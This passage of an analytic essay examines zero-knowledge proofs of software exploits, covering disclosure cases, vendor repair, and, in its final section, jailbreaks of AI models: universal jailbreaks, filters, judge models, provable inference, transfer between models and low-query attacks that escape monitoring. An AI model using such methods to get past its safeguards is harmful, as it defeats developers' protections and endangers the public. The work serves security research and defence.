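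Better models could also make hints less important by finding most flaws without them. Hints matter most for flaws just beyond the reach of current tools. Shakevsky and colleagues report that Antiproof detected 44 of the 46 BountyBench flaws they tested it on. That isn't comparable with the 0% to 12.5% in the table, because detecting a flaw is easier than exploiting it and Antiproof had learned its detectors from earlier flaws. But it suggests that the gap between 13 and 150 successes is out of date.

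### What the benchmarks leave out

The benchmarks measure how much guidance helps, but they can't measure how much it helps to know that a flaw exists, because every task contains one. An agent at BountyBench's lowest level gets no clue where the flaw is, but it is still told to find one. In the earlier stopping model, knowing that a flaw exists mattered mainly to people who would otherwise have given up or never started. To measure this effect, researchers would have to include programs without a known flaw, tell only some searchers which programs had one, and let all searchers decide when to stop. They would also need to use people, or agents with a limited budget and a choice of targets, since publicity can't attract an agent with a fixed task.

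The benchmarks also contain only flaws that somebody had already found and described well enough for others to reproduce. A prover's secret exploit may be harder to find, especially if it combines several flaws.

In another respect the tests are too strict. A searcher who reads a proof can use any attack that satisfies the predicate, but an agent in a benchmark usually has to trigger one particular flaw. CyberGym accepts an input if it crashes the old version of the program but not the patched one. Lee and colleagues point out that this rule can reject an agent that reaches the same vulnerability by a route the patch didn't block. Partly for this reason, they use a language model to judge attempts instead.

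### Kaminsky's thirteen days

The best-known announcement without details came in 2008. Security researcher Dan Kaminsky had found a weakness in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names like example.com into numerical addresses. The weakness let an attacker plant false answers in a DNS server and send its users to the wrong sites. Many vendors released patches together on 8 July, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he explained the attack at a conference in early August.

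On 21 July, Thomas Dullien, who writes as Halvar Flake, posted an essentially correct guess about the flaw. Matasano, a security company that already knew the details, then confirmed them in a blog post. It withdrew the post, but copies had spread, and working exploit code was public within days.

The announcement resembled the statement of a proof. It identified the target and the effect of the attack, and so many vendors acting at once was strong evidence that the attack was real. Experts in a small field needed only 13 days to work out the rest. But they also had the patch, which a proof wouldn't give them. It made servers send their queries from unpredictable port numbers, a general defence against forged answers. Kaminsky's allies hoped that such a broad fix would hide the specific trick, but it still confirmed that forged answers were the problem. Without Matasano's mistake, readers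 might have been unsure for longer whether Dullien was right.

Patches are an even better source of clues today. Lbath and colleagues cite demonstrations in which Mythos Preview used public patches to write exploits for browser engines within hours, and GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each came out. These cases are at the top of the CyberGym scale of hints. A proof of an exploit that appears before any patch gives a searcher much less to work with, but users have no fix if the searcher succeeds.

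### The PHP leak

A more recent example is the PHP flaws, news of which leaked before the patch was ready. On 20 October 2026, a user called petecooper posted about them on Hacker News, a popular forum. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, he disclosed the CVE numbers of two flaws, the maximum severity rating, the affected versions (back to PHP 5), and the effect (an attacker could run code and take over the server). He gave no technical details.

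The consultant later apologised, saying his contact had told him there was no embargo. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic by accidentally breaking the PHP*, he explains that he wanted to warn people who install PHP updates on a four-week cycle. The same motive leads people to publish proofs of exploits. His post was, in effect, a statement without the proof, and it gave the severity rating as 10 when it was 9.2.

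The security company watchTowr soon confirmed that the flaws were real, which removed most of the doubt that a proof would have removed. TechRadar's *Website admins across the world bracing for impact following major PHP flaw* (2026) quotes watchTowr and the researcher Florian Roth, who repeated on X how severe the flaws were and what effect they had. People immediately began looking for more clues. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, correctly predicted from PHP's public pre-release builds which version numbers would contain the fix.

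Exploits followed quickly. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) quotes Amazon's security team, which identified demonstration exploits from about 02:00 UTC on 21 October, roughly 12 hours before PHP released the patch. The timing alone does not show that attackers needed only a day to get from the bare announcement to the attack.

However, Amazon had already recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the post. Amazon says it doesn't know how the attacker got the information. The attacker could have found the flaws independently or got the details from one of the many people preparing the patch. Several leaks were circulating by the 20th, and any of them might have contained more than petecooper's post did. Attackers could also study the fix from the company Chainguard, which was released more than six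 hours before PHP's announcement but after the earliest exploits.

The evidence for a large effect on attention is better. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the official announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and eventually millions. The attempts after the announcement came once the patch and the details were public, so they show how fast attackers react to a full disclosure. Only the thousands beforehand could be due to the leaks.

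Most of those attempts seem to have failed. *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, explains that an exploit built for one server rarely works on the next, because memory layout depends on the PHP build, its extensions and the application. Hacktron found that the best AI models could adapt the exploit to a new target in hours, but the downloadable models it tested couldn't. The article also describes a confirmed campaign in which an attacker took over 24 firewalls. Even with full details, most attackers still had a lot of work to do, and someone starting from a proof's statement would have more.

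The DNS and PHP cases are both famous because something went wrong. When a company announces a flaw without details and nobody works it out before the patch, few people remember it. To estimate how often announcements lead to rediscovery, someone would need a list of announcements compiled before anyone knew the outcomes.

### Project Zero's early announcements

Google has been creating such a list since July 2025. Project Zero, its team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, began a trial in which it publishes a short notice about a week after it reports a flaw. The notice gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report, and the date the 90-day deadline expires. Google does the same for flaws found by Big Sleep, its AI agent.

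The notices are meant to help companies that build other vendors' code into their own products. If these companies know a fix is coming, they can prepare to pass it on to their users quickly. Project Zero argues that the notices won't meaningfully help attackers, because it withholds technical details, demonstration code and anything else it thinks would materially help someone find the flaw.

This argument is convincing for a large product such as Windows, because attackers already assume that it contains serious flaws. It is weaker for a small library that few people have examined, where the product's name might narrow the search to a few thousand lines of code. Readers also know that Project Zero looks for serious flaws and is usually right, which gives them most of the certainty a proof would provide. A proof's statement would also specify the version, the settings and the effect of the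 attack, so it may help attackers even if Project Zero's notices turn out to be harmless.

The results so far concern vendors. Lbath and colleagues found that Google's tracker listed 87 Big Sleep reports by October 2026 and that vendors had fixed 82 of them. The high repair rate doesn't show whether attackers used the notices to find flaws, since attackers who did would have no reason to report what they found.

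Even perfect records might not settle the question soon. If the RAND rate still held, other people would find about 1.4% of flaws within 90 days without any notice, or roughly one flaw in a set of 87. If notices doubled the rate of discovery, the expected number would rise to between two and three, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. If the Android rate of 20% were closer to the truth, doubling the rate of discovery would raise the expected number from about 17 to about 31, which would be easy to detect. Any harm from the notices would therefore be easier to detect if people often rediscovered flaws anyway, provided that the finders came forward.

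## Can a vendor fix a flaw it has not been shown?

A vendor that reads a proof of exploit gets the same clues as an attacker but has a harder job. The attacker needs one input that satisfies the predicate, while the vendor has to change the program so that no such input is left, which usually requires finding the mistake in the code. Sometimes, though, the vendor or its users can remove the vulnerable component without knowing how the attack works.

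### The steps of a repair

Suppose that in 2014 OpenSSL's developers had received Cuéllar and colleagues' proof of Heartbleed instead of a description of the flaw.

Developers usually start by reproducing the failure. If they had been given the malicious request, they could have sent it to a test server and examined the response. The proof's statement specifies the version and configuration, so they could have set up the right server, but they would not have had the request to send. Checking the proof would have convinced them that the failure happens, but they could not have observed it themselves.

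The developer next has to find the cause. With the exploit, they can run the program in a debugger, stop it when it reads memory it shouldn't, and work back to the faulty line. With only the proof, they have to search the code, though in this case the predicate would have pointed them to places where OpenSSL copies data into a reply.

The Heartbleed patch made OpenSSL ignore heartbeat requests whose stated length exceeds their actual length. The patch is short, but nobody could have written it without knowing that the flaw involved heartbeat requests.

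The developers can't test the patch by resending the malicious request, because they don't have it. The proof's predicate helps somewhat, since it is an exact test for failure that they could apply to every input they try. The finder could also help without revealing anything more about her exploit, by publishing a new proof if it still works on the patched version. If she doesn't, either the patch works or she is keeping quiet. In principle, she could also publish a commitment to the exploit with the first proof and later prove that the same input no longer works, though a slightly different input still might.

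Finally, careful developers look for variants, which are other places with the same mistake. They can't do this until they have identified the mistake. OpenSSL, for example, had two copies of the heartbeat code, one for ordinary encrypted connections and one for DTLS, a related protocol used for things like video calls. Both copies had the flaw, and the patch corrected both.

The proof mostly helps before the repair begins, when the vendor is deciding whether the report is real and how many engineers to put on it. That matters if the vendor would otherwise have ignored the finder. But a working exploit in a private report also shows that the flaw is real, and it helps with the repair too.

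### What maintainers ask for

Vendors have hardly any experience with proofs of exploits, so the closest evidence comes from ordinary reports. Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software*, read 250 bounty reports about open-source projects that had led to a CVE entry. They sorted them by the main demonstration in each, and counted how often the maintainer replied with nothing more than a thank-you, if at all:

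| Main demonstration | Share of reports | Maintainer said little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Video or screenshots | 32% | 55% |
| Step-by-step guide | 30% | 36% |
| Payload, such as a script | 25% | 32% |
| Input file, such as one that crashes the program | 13% | 21% |

Ayala and colleagues interpret the short replies to videos as a sign that the maintainers had no further doubts. If that's right, maintainers accept the kind of evidence that Green and colleagues criticise as easy to fake. They may do so partly because the flaws people film are simple to understand. People also have little reason to fake a report, since the average bounty for these flaws was about $57. Distrust doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for flaws with such small bounties, so a proof would solve a problem that few of these maintainers have.

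In 63% of the reports, the reporter and the maintainer discussed the flaw. A finder who wants to keep her exploit secret couldn't answer many of the questions that come up. The study also suggests that maintainers value being able to reproduce a flaw, but it can't show how they treat reports without any demonstration, because it included only successful reports.

Giving a vendor the details of a flaw doesn't guarantee a quick repair either. Of 1,647 bounty reports with a CVE entry, about 64% were closed within a month and 85% within three months. In 21 other cases, a demonstration of the attack was public before the official advisory, and those projects stayed vulnerable for about a year on average. A vendor that also has to find the flaw will presumably take longer.

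A well-staffed vendor can be much faster. In Google's *Pwnium* (2012), the Chrome security team offered $60,000 for each full exploit of its browser, provided contestants handed over everything. The team wanted to fix the bugs and study the techniques to improve its automated tests and the sandbox, which limits what a hijacked browser can do to the rest of the computer. Google received two winning exploits and updated Chrome within 24 hours of each report.

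Google had planned to sponsor an older contest, Pwn2Own, but withdrew because contestants could keep parts of their exploits secret. The organiser disputed this in *Did Google Pwn Pwn2Own?*, saying affected vendors always received full details of the vulnerabilities.

### The vendor as another searcher

If the finder keeps the exploit to herself, the vendor is in a race with attackers who have read the same statement. Suppose the vendor finds the flaw at a constant rate m and each of N attackers finds it at a rate r, all working independently. The chance that the vendor finds it during a short period dt at time t is m·e^(−mt)·dt, and the chance that all the attackers have failed by then is e^(−Nrt). Multiplying the two and adding up over all times gives the vendor's chance of being first:

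m / (m + Nr)

Suppose m is 0.2 a week, so the vendor would take five weeks on average to find the flaw, and r is 0.02, so each attacker would take fifty. Against ten attackers, the vendor has a 50% chance of finding it first. Against forty, it has a 20% chance, even though it searches ten times as fast as any one of them.

The finder can improve these odds by showing the vendor the proof privately before publishing it. If this gives the vendor a four-week head start, its chance rises to 78% against ten attackers and 64% against forty.

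But the vendor also has to write and release a patch after finding the flaw, and the attackers keep searching in the meantime. If this takes d weeks, the chance that no attacker finds the flaw before the patch is out is the earlier figure multiplied by e^(−Nrd). The table assumes a repair time of four weeks and no head start:

| | Ten attackers | Forty attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor finds the flaw first | 50% | 20% |
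| Vendor finds and patches it before any attacker finds it | 22% | 0.8% |
| Vendor gets the exploit at the start and patches it before any attacker finds the flaw | 45% | 4% |

A vendor with the exploit doesn't have to race attackers to find the flaw, which doubles its chances against ten attackers and multiplies them by five against forty. Its chances against forty are still poor because, in this example, the finder publishes the proof on the day the repair begins. If she waits for the patch before publishing, far fewer than forty people may be looking. Users also take time to install patches, so all the figures in the last two rows are too optimistic.

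The model is also too favorable to the vendor because it assumes that only one flaw fits the statement. Suppose there are five, and the vendor finds each of them at a rate of 0.04 a week. On average, it will still find the first after five weeks, but an attacker needs only one flaw, so the vendor has to find all five, which will take about 57 weeks.

The vendor also can't easily tell whether the flaw it has found is the one the finder exploited. The smart-contract tool that RISC Zero promotes publishes a hash of the secret inputs along with the proof, but this helps only if the finder reveals her inputs. The vendor's own exploit for the same flaw would almost never match hers byte for byte, so its hash would be different.

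Sometimes the flaw isn't in the vendor's own code. In 2016 the FBI dropped a court case against Apple because someone had found another way into an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino shooters. Schneier on Security's *Lawful Hacking and Continuing Vulnerabilities* noted at the time that the public knew the method worked but not what it was or which models it affected. The Washington Post later reported that Azimuth Security had combined several exploits, one of which used a flaw in open-source code from Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox. BGR's *How The FBI Cracked The San Bernardino Shooter's iPhone* says Mozilla fixed the flaw about a month after the FBI got in, without knowing about the attack, and that this broke the whole chain of exploits.

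iTnews' *Australian cyber security consultancy reportedly helped unlock San Bernardino iPhone* notes that it couldn't immediately verify the details. If the account is right, a vendor can fix a flaw it has never seen by luck, and Apple could have searched its own code for years without finding this one. An attack that depends on several flaws is easier to break, since removing any one of them may be enough.

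### Repairs that need no attack details

Google's quantum attack is different because vendors can defend against it without seeing the hidden circuits, by switching to post-quantum cryptography. Every version of the attack solves the same mathematical problem. Post-quantum cryptography doesn't rely on that problem, so it would protect against Google's circuits, Schrottenloher's, and any better ones that people design later.

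The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, also exists already. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, it protects some internet traffic, a few small blockchains use it exclusively, and larger ones such as Algorand and Solana have tried it. Switching is still slow because post-quantum cryptography needs more resources and a blockchain's users have to agree to the change.

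The paper also recommends temporary measures. Private channels for submitting payments help prevent hijacking, because thieves don't see the payment until it is too late. If the first suitable quantum computers are slow, they will threaten only keys that have been public for days or longer, and owners can protect themselves by not reusing keys. To choose between these measures, defenders need the published numbers on how fast the attack runs, but they don't need the circuit.

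A memory error in a maintained program is the opposite case. The program mostly works, and the mistake may be in a few lines out of millions. The statement identifies only the program as a whole, which the vendor can't throw away. The vendor could rewrite it, but that would take years and introduce new mistakes. It could also add a general defence, such as a stricter sandbox, which might limit the damage without removing the flaw.

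People can act on a flaw they have not been shown if the statement identifies something they can do without, which may be a feature. In early 2019 Apple turned off group calls in FaceTime because callers could eavesdrop on the people they were calling (Milan, 2019, *macOS 10.14.3*). Apple could have done that given only a statement that named the feature. OpenSSL users could likewise have avoided Heartbleed by compiling the library without heartbeats, which hardly anyone needed, but Cuéllar and colleagues' statement doesn't mention heartbeats. A finder who hides the feature to make the attack harder to find also prevents users from turning the feature off.

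The same applies to smart contracts. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* explains that a valid proof guarantees the hidden transactions would have the same effect on the real blockchain, so if the developers built in a way to pause the contract, they have a good reason to use it. But customers can't withdraw money from a paused contract, and the developers won't know when it is safe to restart it.

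Users can also isolate a device, for example by taking it off the network, but this only stops attacks that come over the network. It wouldn't stop someone who opens a smart lock by typing at its keypad. For unmaintained software, the obvious answer is to retire it. All these measures burden users for as long as they last, whereas a patch is usually very little trouble.

### Getting the exploit to the vendor

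When a flaw does need a patch, a proof is useful to the vendor mainly if it leads the finder to hand over the details. The macOS flaw KeySteal shows what can happen when the finder makes a credible announcement and the vendor won't pay. In February 2019 the German researcher Linus Henze released a video of an app stealing passwords from Keychain, Apple's password store. MacRumors' *macOS Keychain Security Flaw Discovered by Researcher* (2019) reports that he refused to give Apple the details because it had no bounty programme for macOS. Apple did have one for iPhones, according to HotHardware's *Researcher Shares macOS Keychain Exploit With Apple Despite Bug Bounty Shutout*.

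Apple asked for the details, and Henze offered them if it accepted his terms, but he got no answer. About a month after the announcement he gave in. Cult of Mac says he sent Apple the exploit and a patch without a reward, because he thought the problem was too serious. By June his exploit was public, and *KeySteal* (Kohler, 2019) repeated a description saying that it worked on macOS 10.14.3 and earlier. Version 10.14.3 was current when Henze made his announcement, which suggests that Apple fixed the flaw in the next version.

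A zero-knowledge proof would have been better evidence than the video, but it probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. Apple took the claim seriously enough to contact him, and a proof couldn't have settled their disagreement about money.

Once the vendor and finder agree on a price, they have to decide who goes first. The finder might send nothing after being paid, or the vendor might not pay after receiving the exploit. In Green and colleagues' escrow arrangement, a third party holds the money and can run the submitted input against the predicate to see whether it works. Both sides have to trust the third party to release the money properly, and if it runs the test, it also sees the exploit.

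*Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) addresses a related problem in the sale of chip designs, where earlier systems let a seller prove something about one design and then deliver another. It ties the proof to the design with a commitment that the buyer checks at the handover. Substitution is less of a problem for exploits, because any input that satisfies the agreed predicate is what the vendor wanted to buy.

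*VeriML* (2019) explains that a fair exchange traditionally requires a trusted third party, and that a blockchain can take over this role. The best-known method is the zero-knowledge contingent payment, which Gregory Maxwell proposed in 2011. In Bitcoin Core's *zero knowledge contingent payments announcement* (2016), he describes the first real one, in which he paid 0.10 bitcoin for the solution to a large sudoku. For an exploit, it would work like this:

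1. The vendor writes a program that recognises what it wants to buy. This is the target with its predicate, so the vendor doesn't need to know how to attack it.
2. The finder encrypts her exploit w with a random key k and sends the vendor the encrypted file c, along with s, the hash of the key.
3. She proves in zero knowledge that c contains an input the vendor's program accepts and that s is the hash of the key that opens it.
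4. The vendor puts the payment on the blockchain under a rule that the finder can collect it only by publishing a key whose hash is s. If she hasn't done so after about a day, the vendor can take the money back.
5. The finder publishes k to collect the payment, and the vendor uses it to decrypt the exploit.

The vendor therefore has to put up the money to get the key, and the finder can collect that money only by handing the key over. Proving the sudoku solution took about 20 seconds on a laptop. Proving an exploit would take much longer, because the proof has to cover the target's execution as well as the encryption.

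The finder has to send c to the vendor and no one else. The key becomes public when she collects the payment, so if she had posted c on a website with the proof, anyone who saved a copy could then read the exploit.

The early version's proof system needed some initial setup, and Maxwell saw no problem with letting the buyer do it. Matteo Campanelli and colleagues later showed that a dishonest buyer could rig the setup to learn part of the solution without paying, and proposed ways to prevent this. Even a small part of an exploit might be enough for the buyer to find the flaw.

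These protocols guarantee only the swap. The finder can still sell the same exploit to someone else or use it herself, and the vendor can pay and then leave the flaw in place. The vendor may also pay for a flaw it already knows about or has fixed. Scary Beast Security's *$60k is more than enough to encourage disclosure of full exploits* (2012) describes how the company VUPEN won $60,000 at Pwn2Own with the help of a Flash bug that was already fixed in the next version. A vendor could exclude bugs it has already fixed by asking for a proof about its latest development version, but this wouldn't exclude bugs it knows about and hasn't fixed yet.

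The vendor might also want help with the patch, which is a service. According to *Recurring Contingent Service Payment* (2022), Campanelli and colleagues designed the only earlier protocol for exchanging digital coins for a verifiable service. Such protocols need a program that can check whether the seller did the work, and it's hard to see how a program could judge advice about a patch.

No protocol can force a vendor to pay. If the vendor refuses, the finder keeps the exploit and users remain exposed. The finder can still give the vendor the exploit without payment, as Henze did, or sell it elsewhere. She can also publish the proof to pressure the vendor, but this may be hard to distinguish from extortion, and it lets attackers start looking for the flaw before anyone is working on a patch.

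### Why the details should come out eventually

Trail of Bits describes the best practice as waiting 30 days after a timely patch and then publishing the full details. The delay gives users time to install the patch and keeps unskilled attackers from copying the exploit while many systems are still vulnerable. Publication then helps defenders, who might use the details to check old logs for signs of the attack or to look for the same mistake in their own products. The company therefore doesn't regard a proof as a substitute for eventual disclosure.

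This argument is convincing for ordinary software. Once most users have the patch, hiding the details of the flaw protects few people, and attackers can often work them out from the patch anyway. A finder who never publishes the details mainly deprives defenders of them.

The 30-day rule is harder to apply to Google's circuits because the 30 days have no obvious starting point. Some blockchains may switch to quantum-resistant cryptography years before others, and bitcoins with lost keys will never switch. Trail of Bits says that without knowing what the circuits contain, it can't judge whether Google was right to withhold them.

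## What changes when the target is an AI model?

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually has a copy of the program, which she needs to make a proof. The most capable AI models mostly run on their developers' own computers, so a person who gets past such a model's safeguards sees only her prompts and the model's replies, which anyone could have made up.

The usual attack is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce output its developer tried to prevent through training or filters, such as instructions for a weapon. A universal jailbreak works on most forbidden requests, so whoever has one can use it for a new purpose without further work.

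### What would the statement specify?

A product's name isn't enough to identify the target, because developers can change the model behind the name. The statement would need a commitment to the weights of a particular version, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds.

Most developers also add filters, which are separate programs that read the request or the reply and block it if it looks dangerous. An attack that works on the model alone may fail against the complete service, so the statement has to specify the filters too. Proof systems don't handle such filters well yet. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to prove replies from commercial services, but its first version leaves out these filters, each of which would need its own commitment.

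Models pick their words partly at random, so a prover can keep trying until an attack works, as with a randomised memory layout. An attack that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The statement therefore needs a limit on queries, and readers need some assurance that the prover kept to it. Deriving the model's random choices from a hash of the prompt would help, but she could keep changing an irrelevant word until the attack worked, much as some contestants did with faulty circuits in the contest over Google's attack. A stricter statement could require success in 90 runs out of 100, which would take 100 times the computation.

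A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the amount of computation depends on how many there are. The length of the computation trace therefore reveals roughly how long the prompt and reply are together. The choice of proof system can also reveal an upper limit on that length. FlashProve, a prototype from the AI company Anthropic, handles at most 1,024 tokens, so a jailbreak proof made with it would show that the attack and the reply fit into about 750 words.

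Success is harder to specify when the target is an AI model. The smart lock had an UNLOCK call, but nothing inside a model marks a reply as harmful, so researchers usually have another language model judge the replies. A prover could use her secret prompt to make the target write something harmless that the judge mistakes for harmful, and nobody could catch the mistake because the reply must stay secret too. The proof would also have to cover the judge's computation, and the judge used in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) had 70 billion weights. If the judge is public, attackers could use it to test their own attempts, as contestants did with Google's test for circuits.

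For a universal jailbreak, the statement would list several forbidden requests and require the same attack to work on all of them. OpenAI used a similar test in its 2025 bounty for ChatGPT agent, which offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak that got answers to all ten of the bounty's questions about biological and chemical dangers.

### Who can vouch for a hosted model?

To prove what a model did, the prover has to run the computation inside the proof system, which requires the model's weights. She can do this herself for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but for a closed model, somebody with access to the computation has to attest to what the model did.

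The developer could use special chips that sign a record of the software they ran. Song objects that this shifts trust to the chip's manufacturer and doesn't cover some processors that AI companies use, such as Google's TPUs. The developer could instead sign each reply, but Song dismisses these signed receipts because they come from the party that might be cheating.

That objection is weaker for jailbreaks. Song worries about companies that secretly run a cheaper model than the one they advertise, but a developer has no obvious reason to invent a jailbreak of its own product. If the developer automatically signed every reply, its signature on a harmful one would amount to an admission. The finder could then prove in zero knowledge that she has a prompt and a reply with a valid signature, and that the judge classifies the reply as harmful. The proof wouldn't have to cover the target model.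 But this depends on the developer choosing to sign its replies, which nobody can force it to do.

Without the developer's cooperation, a finder could still show that the developer's server sent a harmful reply, which is what users mostly care about. She could use a protocol like DECO, which Fan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020. It lets a user prove what a website sent her over an ordinary encrypted connection. A second party takes part in the connection so that the user can't forge the site's messages, but she can keep most of the contents secret from that party. Anyone else has to trust that the two didn't collude. The finder still couldn't show which version of the model produced the reply or which filters were on.

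### How large a model can a proof cover?

The remaining option is for the developer to prove the model's computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents a similar system for open-weight models. The table also includes zkLLM, an older system, using figures from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

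| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Keeps the weights secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | no |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | about 110 tokens a second | 18.8 MB | yes |

These systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its weights for any one token, which saves FlashProve a lot of work. Even so, the technology has improved quickly. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports a comparison by Anthropic in which an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At its average speed, FlashProve proves 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds.

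Proving still takes far more computation than running the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times the processor time of an ordinary service, and Solberg's is 41 to 50 times. A company would hesitate to accept that overhead for every reply, but a finder needs only a few proofs. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, so ten runs of a universal jailbreak on an open-weight model would take about 15 minutes and cost 64 cents, not counting the judge.

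Neither FlashProve nor Sable hides the prompt. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and anyone checking a FlashProve proof needs the model's fingerprint, the prompt and the reply. FlashProve keeps the model's weights secret, but a proof of a jailbreak would need to hide the prompt instead.

A finder could fix this by adding a second zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she knows a prompt, a reply and a FlashProve or Sable proof that the checking software accepts. This requires turning the checking software into a circuit. Solberg has started doing this for Sable, mainly to make the proofs smaller. Checking one of his proofs takes about 4.2 million hash operations. At the speed he measured, proving those would take about 12 seconds, but he hasn't measured another part of the work or finished the rest of the circuit.

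Current proofs are also too weak to establish a jailbreak. To save work, Song's system checks a random sample of the computation, and its default guarantee doesn't rule out a provider replacing just under half the tokens in a reply. That is enough to catch a company that runs a cheaper model for the whole reply, but a prover with an open-weight model could take a refusal and rewrite nearly half of it to sound like compliance.

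By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of a given text. An optional mode covers a whole reply but applies a looser test, and Solberg notes that it accepts a reply that someone cut short. Models sometimes start to comply and then refuse, so a finder could cut off the refusal and still pass the test. Sable is stricter because it proves every token and where the reply stops.

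The proof may also be about a different version of the model from the one the service runs. Ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary from run to run, so both FlashProve and Sable substitute a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. If matches were independent from token to token, a stretch of 20 tokens would match only about 5% of the time. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies fully matched the most likely tokens of FlashProve's version. A jailbreak doesn't need an exact match, but one that works on the real service could fail on the provable version, or the other way round. Song's system checks the floating-point computation itself, but the complete proof Song reports for a single reply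 is for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

Developers may also be reluctant to offer such proofs. FlashProve reveals the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* says neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it.

### When is a jailbreak news?

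Experts generally assume that every model has some jailbreak, so a proof that a particular model has one would surprise hardly anyone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

AISI also found that some jailbreaks had become much harder to find. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. A proof is more significant if its statement includes the full set of filters and a small number of queries.

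Anthropic's tests of its filters show how quickly the reasonable belief about whether an attack exists can change. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version, and none of them found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, but a reader might reasonably have concluded that such an attack was very hard to find or didn't exist.

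In February 2025 Anthropic put a more practical version of its filters online for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to beat it. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic announced this without publishing the attack, so the public learned that the filters could be beaten within a week and didn't need a cryptographic proof to believe it. No one has reported tracking whether the news encouraged more people to try.

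In January 2026, Anthropic reported that about 1,700 hours of attacks on its next generation of filters had produced one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The next month, AISI researchers announced a fully automated method that could produce universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's earlier filters. The method triggers many flags while it searches, so a developer that monitors for suspicious patterns across many requests may be able to stop it.

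The query limit also matters for this reason. If a statement permits hundreds of thousands of queries, readers may suspect an automated search and conclude that better monitoring would have caught it. A limit of 20 is more alarming. Other attackers also learn from it that, once they have the attack, they can use it with too few queries for a developer to notice.

AISI's experts spent seven hours and a crowd spent thousands, which suggests that skill matters a great deal, although the hours in these reports can't be compared directly because the models and tests differ. A proof may therefore be of little use to an amateur.

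### Attacks that work on several models

An exploit for OpenSSL doesn't usually work on a competing library. But a jailbreak for one AI model can work on another, because developers train their models on similar data in similar ways. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues developed attacks on open-weight models and then tried them on closed ones. The attacks succeeded 66% of the time against Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude 2.

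Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found transfer less dependable. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, they tested attacks of the same kind on 13 open-weight models and got inconsistent results. How well an attack transfers seems to depend heavily on how the developer trained the target to refuse.

In April 2025 the security company HiddenLayer said that one prompt template, with small changes, worked on models from all the major developers. HiddenLayer sells protection for AI systems, so it had an interest in a dramatic result. In a public competition that year, people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded. The organisers reported that attacks often carried over from one model to another.

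A proof that an exploit works on one AI model is also evidence that other models may be vulnerable. If an attack on one developer's model has an independent 40% chance of working on each of five competitors' models, there is a 92% chance that it works on at least one of them. In reality the chances aren't independent, and models with a common origin would tend to fail together.

Attackers also benefit from transfer, because they can look for the attack on an open-weight model, where no developer sees their attempts or bans their accounts, and then try promising candidates on the closed model named in the statement. A finder who proves that her attack works on models from three companies makes the warning more useful, but she also shows attackers that they can ignore the quirks of any one model and look for something the three have in common.

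If models from several developers share a flaw, a fix by one developer leaves the other models exposed and may alert attackers to try them. Open-weight models are harder to protect because their developers can publish a corrected version but can't recall copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who runs a copy can leave out the filters.

### How a few examples help a developer

Developers can rarely trace a jailbreak to a faulty line of code. They usually respond by training the model or its filters to recognise attacks of that kind, and examples are very useful for this training.

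In 2024, Peng and colleagues measured how useful a single successful example is to a defence. They tested six families of jailbreak on three models, each protected by a filter that read incoming requests. They gave the defence only one successful example from each family. A language model then attempted 1,000 imitations per family, and the researchers trained the filter on the results and on ordinary harmless requests.

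New attacks from the same families then succeeded 99.6% less often, and attacks that the researchers had altered in ways new to the defence succeeded 93.6% less often. The filter rejected only slightly more harmless requests than before. Producing more imitations helped a lot, but using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly. A developer with a single example can therefore do most of the remaining work with inexpensive computation.

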